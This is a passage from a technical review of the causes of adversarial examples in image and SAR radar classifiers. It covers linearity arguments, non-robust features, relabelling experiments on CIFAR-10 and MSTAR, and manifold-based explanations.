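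*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. The proof directly supports the linear explanation because it shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, so the network is close to linear there and the geometric argument applies. The constants in the theorem grow with depth, so 0.8% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The result can fail if the number of layers grows as a power of the number of input dimensions, because a random network that deep can compute almost the same output for every input, and then no small change can flip its answer.

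Most radar classifiers are convolutional networks, which this theory covered later than other designs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), that proof did not show how to find them and allowed larger perturbations than necessary.

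These theorems are the best support for a cause independent of the sensor, because they apply to random networks, which haven't been trained on photographs or radar images. But a random network also doesn't favor the correct class. Training can widen the gap between the correct class's score and the others, and can make the function less linear near the training images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

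### Copied channels and cropped images on MSTAR

In the 2021 study of six networks described in the previous section, Li, Huang and colleagues also changed the number of inputs to their radar classifiers. Copying the one-channel radar image into three channels, the number in a colour photograph, raised the attack success rate, and cropping the image often lowered it. Both effects had exceptions, depending on the network and the attack.

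At first sight this is what the linear argument predicts, since copying triples n and cropping reduces it. But the copies contain nothing new, so it is worth working out where the extra vulnerability comes from. Let a, b and c be the weights that a linear classifier gives to the three copies of one pixel. On any clean image the copies are equal, and the classifier behaves as if it had a single channel with weight a + b + c. An attacker who can change only the original image shifts the score through this pixel by at most

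ε|a + b + c|.

An attacker who can change each copy separately can shift it by

ε(|a| + |b| + |c|).

Copying lets the second attacker shift the score further than the first only when at least two of the channels' weights have opposite signs. Otherwise, both can shift it by the same amount. With weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, both attackers can shift the score by 0.03ε. With weights of 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01, the first can shift it by 0.01ε and the second by 0.05ε. The same holds for small changes in a deep network, with each channel's gradient in place of its weight.

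Random starting weights often differ in sign. If a, b and c are independent draws from the same normal distribution, |a| + |b| + |c| is on average √3 times as large as |a + b + c|, which agrees with the √n rule for three times as many inputs. Because the three copies are identical, their first-layer weights receive identical updates, so training preserves the differences between them unless weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks them. At least part of the extra vulnerability would then come from the random starting weights. Giving the three channels equal starting weights would test this, because copying should then add no vulnerability.

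Networks pretrained on photographs may have a related weakness. Some of their filters detect colour by subtracting one channel from another. These filters barely respond to a grey radar image, but an attacker can activate them by changing the channels separately.

Someone who alters the scene or the radar echoes gains none of this extra reach, because the computer makes the three copies afterwards and they all change together. The copying experiment measures a weakness in how researchers feed radar images to photograph classifiers, and we learn little from it about radar images themselves.

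Cropping is harder to interpret. Trimming an image from 128 to 64 pixels a side leaves a quarter of the pixels, so the √n rule would halve the reachable shift. But cropping MSTAR images also removes clutter, and Shaya showed that a network can often identify the vehicle from the clutter alone. Without the clutter, the true class may have a smaller lead, which would make the attack easier. Which effect is larger could depend on how much each network relies on the clutter. That would explain the exceptions, but it would also mean that the number of inputs is not enough to predict the result.

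The number of inputs also affects comparisons between sensors. A standard ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels in three channels, or 150,528 numbers, about nine times as many as a one-channel MSTAR image contains. By the √n rule, the photograph classifier's reachable shift is about three times as large at the same ε. This difference alone could make it look more fragile than a radar classifier.

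### Linear classifiers that resist attack

A linear classifier can be hard to fool, so linearity alone is not sufficient to make one vulnerable. Li, Fan and colleagues provide an extreme case in their study of the causes of adversarial examples. They generated 11 classes of random images, each with its pixels confined to a narrow band of brightness: 0 to 23 for the first class, 24 to 47 for the second, and so on. Average brightness, which is a linear score, is enough to separate the classes. The centres of neighbouring bands are about 23 grey levels apart, so an attacker has to move the average pixel by about 12 levels to reach the midpoint. Adding pixels doesn't help the attacker, because if the score is the sum of the pixel values, doubling the number of pixels doubles both the shift that a given ε can produce and the gap between the classes.

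Changing each pixel by ε can shift a linear classifier's score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixels. This shift matters only if it is large compared with the correct class's lead over the other classes, and the linear argument does not explain why that lead should be small. The boundary-tilting account of adversarial examples starts from the fact that a linear classifier becomes fragile when its weights add up over many pixels in which the classes barely differ.

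Li, Fan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three datasets, each with 11 classes, 1,000 training images per class and the same image size. One used the band images, one used ordinary ImageNet categories, and one used the same photographs edited in different styles, with each style as a class. In the style set, two different scenes in the same style often differ more than the same scene in two styles. Under FGSM, the band classifier was the most robust and the style classifier the least. The number of input dimensions can't explain this ranking because it was the same for all three. Robustness instead increased with the distance between classes relative to the spread within them.

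MSTAR may be more like the style set, because a tank's radar image changes greatly as it turns, while two kinds of tank seen from the same angle can look alike. If so, MSTAR classifiers would be fragile because of how the classes are arranged, and photograph classifiers trained on equally similar classes should be just as fragile.

Li, Fan and colleagues also tested linearity directly by training small networks on handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay. If large linear weights caused the errors, stronger decay should have made the networks more accurate under attack. It had no consistent effect on accuracy, though it clearly changed how confident the networks were. They concluded that linearity contributes to the networks' high confidence in wrong answers, but that the accuracy results alone did not show that it causes the errors.

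This test is inconclusive because shrinking the weights may shrink the lead along with the gradient. For instance, halving all the scores halves both, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before and only the network's confidence falls. A better test would reduce the gradient while keeping the lead fixed.

They next considered the rule that a network's class probabilities must add up to 1, which forces some class to gain whenever another loses. Removing the rule lowered confidence. It slightly raised accuracy against attacks with budgets below about 0.1 and lowered it above that. Linearity and the sum rule together seemed to matter more. When they replaced the last layer with one that compares an image's features with stored patterns, which removes both, accuracy under strong attacks levelled off well above that of ordinary networks.

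This result comes from FGSM alone, and a weak attack can make such a layer look more robust than it is. The layer's response follows a bell curve, which is almost flat far from the stored patterns. The gradient there is close to zero, so FGSM can miss a damaging perturbation nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work that broke many defences of this kind by approximating the hidden gradient.

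Two of the study's smaller experiments also changed robustness without changing the number of input dimensions. On CIFAR-10, removing the training images that ten shallow classifiers had all misclassified improved robustness more than removing the same number at random. On handwritten digits, networks became less robust as the number of classes rose from two to ten, even with a fixed number of training images.

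### Tracing the bends in a network

A ReLU network's output is exactly linear as long as the same units stay on, and it bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method that finds every bend along a straight line between two images. It calculates where first-layer units switch along the line, cuts the line at those points, and repeats this for the next layer within each segment. Earlier methods checked only a sample of points and could miss bends between them.

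Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to lines that run from an image to its FGSM version. If the network were exactly linear over the distance of the attack, each line would contain one linear piece. The lines crossed many pieces, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of pieces on attack lines to pieces on random lines was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. About a quarter of the attack lines therefore crossed no more pieces than the random ones.

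A line with many small bends can still be almost straight, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%. They concluded that the main assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That conclusion holds for the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same linear piece. The 250% figure is less decisive against a looser version, because the effect of an attack depends only on the slope along the attack line. The gradient's other components, which number in the thousands, can change greatly while this slope stays fairly steady. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that linear predictions closely matched measured vulnerability on CIFAR-10, but they used very small budgets, at most 0.5% of the pixel range. Measuring the slope along each attack line at several budgets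 would show how far the linear approximation holds.

The advantage of iterated attacks over one-step attacks is another sign of curvature. If the loss were linear, extra steps would not improve on FGSM's single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the linear theory does not easily explain why PGD works better. One-step attacks also largely fail on speech recognition. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MSTAR, PGD did only slightly better than FGSM. This could mean that radar classifiers are nearly linear over the distance of an attack, or only that the tests did not run PGD at full strength.

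Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones. Networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on guaranteed limits to how far an attack can move the output, had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' original suggestion that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

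The two findings are compatible if vulnerability to attack depends on how steep the function is. A linear function can be steep or almost flat, and an almost flat one is hard to attack. Adversarial training seems to make the function both less curved and less steep around each image.

### Steepness and resolution

A weaker form of the linear argument therefore holds. For a small budget, an attack succeeds when ε times the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient is larger than the lead. Across several training methods, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost one-to-one relation between average gradient size and vulnerability. But this holds for nearly any smooth function, so it doesn't explain why trained networks have such large gradients. Their √n rule offers an explanation, and newer experiments make it possible to check the size of the effect.

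Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. Each image came in four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For every network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust networks fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated pictures.

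Larger images require smaller changes per pixel, as the √n rule predicts, but the size of the reduction varies too much for a fixed rule. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of inputs by 39. If the lead stayed the same, the required change per pixel would fall by a factor of √39, and its square by a factor of 39. In undefended networks, the squared change fell by a factor of 8 for ResNet-50 and 28 for the smaller MobileNet on the food images, and by a factor of about 130 for ResNet-50 on the generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size matters more when a task depends on weak cues, as identifying an image generator probably does.

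One of their designs raises a further doubt because it resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it with CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web. The encoder's weights are frozen and it reads the same number of inputs whatever the original resolution, yet the squared change needed on the food photographs still fell by a factor of 6.5. Something other than the scaling of the weights must contribute, such as the fine detail that larger images retain or the extra pixels that an attacker can change before the resizing.

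High-dimensional geometry has been a rival explanation for the effect of image size. In a cube with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the boundary of any region that fills less than half of it. If images were spread evenly enough through the cube, almost every image would then lie near a class boundary, whatever the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem, which gives the probability of an adversarial example (or an outright error) as at least

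1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

Here γ is the mean squared change per pixel and U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. The bound approaches 1 for large n, but only if U does not grow too quickly.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the cube. These values are rough because the calculation relied heavily on altered copies of the images, but they are far above the theorem's limit of about πγ, since γ in these attacks was typically 0.0001 or less. With the measured values, the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

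The theorem can't explain adversarial examples in both radar and optical images. Speckle spreads radar images over more directions than photographs, but a λ of 0.0003 would require a box whose sides average 99.97% of the full range of pixel values. MSTAR images, which are mostly dark, are unlikely to come close. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the design of networks.

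Repeating their experiment on radar would add another complication, because shrinking a SAR image averages neighbouring pixels and so weakens the speckle. Averaging the intensities of four pixels with independent speckle halves the speckle relative to the mean. Any change in robustness could then come from the weaker speckle as well as the smaller number of inputs. Enlarging MSTAR images by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with photographs, would not weaken the speckle. If the √n rule applies to radar, going from 128 to 256 pixels a side should then double the sum of the absolute gradients.

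## Non-robust features in the training data

A network that relies on faint patterns needs steep gradients, because a small difference in the pixels has to produce a large difference in the output. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary datasets contain many such patterns and that networks learn them because they help predict the label. On this view, an adversarial perturbation weakens the faint evidence for the right class and adds faint evidence for a wrong one, without a person noticing either change.

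Much of the cause would then lie in the data. Radar images and photographs hold different patterns, even when the same network classifies both.

### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

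E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can alter the inputs so that, on average, the feature points to the wrong class.

For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x + c, an attacker with a 2-norm budget of ε can lower y · f(x) by up to ε‖w‖₂, so the second average equals the first minus ε‖w‖₂. If the correlation is 0.3, ‖w‖₂ is 1 and ε is 0.5, the second average is −0.2 and the feature is non-robust. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 makes ‖w‖₂ equal to 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the images in the direction of w. A useful linear feature is therefore non-robust when the images vary little in the direction of w.

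Ilyas and colleagues also studied two classes with normally distributed inputs. The best classifier weights each independent direction in proportion to the gap between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose the averages are ±1 in the first direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 10. A typical input from the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Moving it by 0.2 toward the other class in the second direction lowers the score to zero, the boundary between the classes, while the same move in the first direction lowers it only to 1.8. Adversarial training changes the classifier as if every direction had extra variance, which reduces the weight on the second direction most.

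The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper in August 2019, and two criticised the definition. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all real images but behaves differently on images very close to them. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built features that count as useful and non-robust only because they combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, so their case rests on the experiments, which don't depend on the definition.

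### Removing non-robust features from a dataset

The first experiment tested whether changing only the training images can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the network's second-to-last layer produced nearly the same values for it as for x. They gave the altered image the label of x.

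The random starting image is unrelated to that label, so anything in the new image that predicts the label should come from features that the adversarially trained network uses, which are mostly robust. Ilyas and colleagues called the result the robust dataset. They made a non-robust dataset in the same way with an ordinarily trained network, then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training. The table gives these networks' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attack budgets measured in the 2-norm.

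| Training images | Training method | No attack (%) | ε = 0.25 (%) | ε = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

These budgets are small. An ε of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels. The ordinary network fails completely at this budget, while the network trained on the robust dataset gets more than a fifth of the images right.

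This result counts against any explanation based on the architecture or the training method alone, including the strict linear one. The networks had the same kind of layers and training, but differed in robustness because of their data. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the altered images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

However, much of the original robustness was lost. At ε = 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset kept about 77% accuracy on its own training images, 62% on new images made in the same way and 48% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the losses to imperfect generalisation and to the difference between altered and ordinary images.

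In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that the remaining robustness is substantial. They tested networks trained on robust datasets against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255. One network kept 12.37% accuracy, compared with 14.35% under PGD. This does not contradict the earlier figures, because the budget was larger. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives a 2-norm of 0.87, well above the 0.25 and 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that making a network robust requires changing the model as well as the data.

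### Learning from the wrong labels

The second experiment asked whether the perturbations themselves contain anything useful. It had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb each training image slightly until the network assigns it a chosen wrong class.
3. Give the perturbed image that wrong class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with their true labels.

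In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose each wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog had the label "frog" and every frog had the label "horse". The perturbations had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, so to a person the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

A person who learned from the second version would call every dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With random wrong labels, accuracy was 63.3%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with the second version's labels and 87.9% with random wrong labels.

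The result surprised people because every training example looked mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues explain that pushing a picture of a dog towards "frog" adds faint patterns that real frogs also have. The new network learns to associate those patterns with the label "frog", and then finds them in clean pictures of frogs. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second one would have learned patterns that don't help it recognise real frogs.

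The experiment also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. If the features were mixed, the attack would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would stay linked to the original animal, and a network that learned the useful part would label dogs as frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure, using an adversarially trained network to generate the perturbations. Such a network relies less on faint patterns, so a new network should learn little from its perturbations. The researchers also tested each network trained on shifted labels a second time, with the next class in the list as the correct answer.

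| Source of the perturbations | Wrong labels | Accuracy on true labels (%) | Accuracy on shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Random | 63.3 | |
| Ordinary network | Next class | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained network | Random | 25.2 | |
| Adversarially trained network | Next class | 5.8 | 65.5 |

The new network mostly learned to label dogs as frogs when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. With perturbations from the ordinary network, it classified images by the faint patterns more often than by the visible animal, although every training image contained both.

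### Leaks and copied behaviour

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), another *Distill* comment, pointed out a flaw in the random-label version. Random labels make the visible content useless for predicting the label, so a network can benefit from learning even a very weak visible cue that the attack adds. If every perturbation towards "ship" makes the picture slightly bluer, a network could learn to associate blue with ships, and that colour is a robust feature.

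To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet subset, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Leakage may therefore explain a larger share of the result than Goh's comment suggests, and nonlinear features might reveal still more of it. On the next-class version, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% total for that version is therefore stronger evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

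Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 images that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A network trained on these pictures and labels then recognised 91% of real digits.

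Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that a new network trained on them partly copies the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their own theory describes this copying of useful features. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green. A second network trained on that label learns to link green with frogs, which also helps it recognise real frogs. The reply is reasonable, but Wallace's result still shows that networks can learn from wrong labels without adversarial examples. The copied features could be robust ones, such as background colour. The relabelling experiment therefore needs both the next-class version and the control with an adversarially trained network to isolate non-robust features.

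### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran built attacks that fool one network without adding anything that another network can use. The method uses the target network f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture and different random starting weights. The attack searches within the budget for an image that minimises

J(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

J is the training loss, as before, with the network as its first argument, and t is the wrong class. The first term pushes the target network towards predicting t, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. Patterns that all the networks associate with t would raise the second term, so the attack avoids them.

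With an infinity-norm budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, always using the next class as the new label. A new network trained on these attacks classified 2.5% of clean images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, so it had learned only to match the visible content with the wrong label.

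Such attacks are bugs in the sense of the original paper's title, and they are easy to find. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs would not remove all of it. They also see the attacks' failure to transfer between networks as support for their claim, because these perturbations lack the features that networks share. A later paper, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from those that do not. It calls the latter "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

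Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD weaken another part of the defence. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks trained on next-class labels follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones, citing 43.7% against 16.2%. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment, the networks showed the same preference with 2-norm attacks (33.2% against 27.3%) but the opposite with infinity-norm attacks. There, 23.7% of answers matched the true label, which the non-robust features indicate, and 40.4% matched the shifted label, which the visible features indicate. The preference therefore depends on the attack, although the non-robust features were still useful in the infinity-norm case, since 23.7% is well above chance.

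A network can also become vulnerable when its training data contain hardly any faint patterns to learn. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two classes and withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the mislabelled ones, failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels had made its output change sharply in response to small changes in the input. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network.

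Mislabelling is probably a less important cause of fragility for MSTAR, because the organisers of a staged collection know which vehicle they are imaging. If MSTAR classifiers are as fragile as photograph classifiers despite cleaner labels, mislabelling is unlikely to be the main shared cause.

### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. Besides supervised training, they tried three self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and measured its accuracy.

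To compare the methods fairly, they divided this accuracy by the same method's accuracy when trained on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, supervised training scored 0.880 with the robust dataset and 0.645 with the non-robust one. The diffusion model scored 0.861 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

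Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method and are not real features of the images. They also found that perturbations transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods. If non-robust features depended only on the data, the training method should affect transfer less.

But their test may be unfair to non-robust features. Each image in the non-robust dataset looks like a random picture unrelated to its label. A self-supervised method never uses the label, so little in its training pushes it to represent a faint pattern when the image contains a much more prominent object. Low scores show that these methods do not pick up the patterns, but the supervised results show that the patterns still predict the label.

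This suggests that a shared cause would involve a combination of the data and the training objective. Radar and photograph classifiers are usually trained with the same objective, which rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label. A radar network first trained to fill in missing parts of images might depend on fewer faint patterns.

### Fragments of visible patterns

Non-robust features can be related to what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish faint patterns that are accidents of a dataset from those that are small parts of something visible. They describe the second kind as entangled with robust features. For example, a few pixels of a dog's nose could be enough to predict "dog", and an attacker could change them without altering the dog that a person sees.

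They tested this by combining the two methods of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained one network on perturbed images with random wrong labels, so that it learned mostly non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from the robust features of an adversarially trained network. If non-robust features were accidental and unrelated to robust ones, the rebuilt images would not contain them, and the first network's accuracy would stay at chance.

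On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 21% to 23% for test images built with four levels of adversarial training, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, it was 24% to 31%, compared with 11% from guessing. To rule out leakage, Springer and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on consistently shifted labels, so that visible content should lower accuracy. Accuracy was then 22% to 24% on the ImageNet subset but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. The evidence for entanglement is therefore fairly good for the larger ImageNet images but weak for the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

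Radar data could contain both kinds of faint pattern. A slight difference in brightness between two scattering points on a tank might be a small part of a visible pattern. The background clutter, which networks can often use to identify an MSTAR vehicle, might be an accident of the dataset. Running this test on MSTAR would show which kind matters more. A network that had learned mainly accidents should do well on ordinary test images but no better than chance on the rebuilt ones.

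### Why training favours faint patterns

A dataset could contain useful non-robust features without a network learning them. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, offer a theory of why ordinary training leads a network to learn them. Their model divides an image into patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern for the class, such as a cat's ears, with strength α, and many contain a weak pattern that looks like noise, with strength β. The network has two layers and an activation function that is roughly cubic for small inputs.

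Early in training, the network's weight on the strong pattern, A, and its weight on the weak pattern, B, grow in proportion to

A² × (sum of α³ over the strong patches) and B² × (sum of β³ over the weak patches).

In a simulation, Li and Li used one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster. Because each weight's growth also depends on its own square, a small lead soon becomes a large one. Once the network classifies the training images correctly using the weak pattern, the loss is near zero and A almost stops growing. The network therefore never learns the strong pattern properly, although that pattern alone would have been enough to classify the images.

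An attacker can replace the weak pattern in every patch with the weak pattern of another class. Li and Li proved that, under their assumptions, ordinary training gives almost perfect accuracy on clean test images and that this attack almost always fools the network. The attacker needs to know the patterns but doesn't need access to the network. In the simulation, the budget was 1.2, enough to erase a pattern of strength 1 but not one of strength 2.

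Adversarial training begins in the same way. Once the weak pattern becomes important to the network, the attack starts to cancel it and its weight stops growing. The strong pattern survives the attack, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B, which happened after about 150 epochs in the simulation. Li and Li found that deep networks trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers also relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones, and that adversarial training reversed this.

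The proof covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and it assumes that the data contain many weak patches whose combined effect exceeds that of the strong ones. It can therefore explain why a network would prefer the weak patches in radar images only if those images contain enough of them, which someone would have to measure.

### What the account predicts for radar

If non-robust features are the shared cause, radar and photograph classifiers fail by the same process but rely on different patterns, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label and those patterns differ between datasets. The degree of vulnerability could also differ, since one dataset may contain more faint, predictive patterns than another. This is a version of the hypothesis that the mechanism is the same everywhere but its strength depends on a property of the data.

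*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* attributes the concentration of wrong labels on MSTAR ultimately to the targets themselves. That fits this account, because a small change can make a model confuse two vehicles that share many faint patterns. The concentration is equally consistent with ordinary similarity between vehicles.

The way researchers convert echoes to pixels should also affect robustness, but the two theoretical models predict different effects. On a linear scale, grass and shadow are dark and their pixel values vary little, so the model of Ilyas and colleagues would give large weights to any useful pattern there, making the classifier fragile. Li and Li's model depends instead on the strength of each pattern. Suppose a vehicle has 20 scattering points, each ten times as strong as a background pixel, and treat each pixel as a patch. The cubes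 of the strong pixels add up to 20,000 times the cube of one background pixel. An MSTAR image has only 16,384 pixels, so the whole background could not contribute as much, and the network would learn the scattering points first and be fairly robust.

On a logarithmic scale that spans 40 dB, with the scattering points at the top, the same background pixels have half the value of the scattering points. The 20 points then count for only as much as 160 background pixels, and the faint patterns could easily outweigh them. This calculation overstates the background's influence because it treats its full brightness as predictive. Still, training the same network on both scales, and attacking both versions with changes of equal physical energy, would help show which model describes radar better.

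No published study appears to have run the relabelling experiment on SAR images. The closest result comes from *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), which trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, on MSTAR. The model reached 99.05% accuracy on the original images and drew most of its information from the area around the vehicle. The researchers then altered one background pixel in each image so that it matched the class, and that pixel became by far the most informative input. A radar classifier will therefore use a meaningless pattern if it predicts the label. Because the researchers planted this pattern, the experiment does not show whether MSTAR contains faint predictive patterns of its own.

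A relabelling experiment on MSTAR would perturb each training image towards the next vehicle in the list, give it that vehicle's label, train a new network on the results and test that network on clean images. Accuracy well above 10% on the true labels would support the account, especially if perturbations from an adversarially trained network gave much lower accuracy. If the new network instead labelled clean images as the next vehicle, as happened with Nakkiran's special attacks, the perturbations would be exploiting quirks of one network, and the fragility of radar classifiers would need another explanation.

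The experiment could also fail on MSTAR because the training set has only 2,747 images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Repeating it on 2,747 CIFAR-10 images would show whether that many are enough for a network to learn from faint patterns.

A success would also need a further check, because MSTAR's training and test images were recorded under nearly the same conditions, and a network could use quirks of the recording to classify both. Researchers could restrict the perturbations to the vehicle and its shadow, then test the new network on the same vehicles at another site. Accuracy above chance would mean that the faint patterns belong to the vehicles' radar signatures, while a fall to chance would mean that they most likely belong to the original recording conditions. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, could still explain even a clear success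 if perturbations exploit overlaps that similar networks share.

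## Directions outside the data manifold

A pattern that predicts the label is easy to attack if images vary little along it, and images vary little in most directions. An MSTAR image has 16,384 pixels, so it is a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, which is the ambient dimension of the data. Almost every point in that space would look like random noise. Images of a tank fill only a tiny part of the space because they depend on a few things, such as the direction the tank faces and the radar's downward angle. According to the manifold hypothesis, real inputs of any kind lie close to a thin, usually curved set called the data manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary.

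Three different explanations of adversarial examples use the word "manifold". Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets that random sampling misses. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the decision boundary can tilt until it almost touches the data. Other researchers argue that training does not control how a network responds to changes in directions in which the training data do not vary.

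### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial inputs to the rational numbers, which a random draw almost never hits although every real number has rationals arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin turned this analogy into a classifier for separating positive from negative numbers. It labels a number "plus" if it is positive and irrational or negative and rational, and "minus" otherwise. A random number is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores perfectly in any random test. Yet every number it labels correctly has numbers arbitrarily close to it that the classifier gets wrong.

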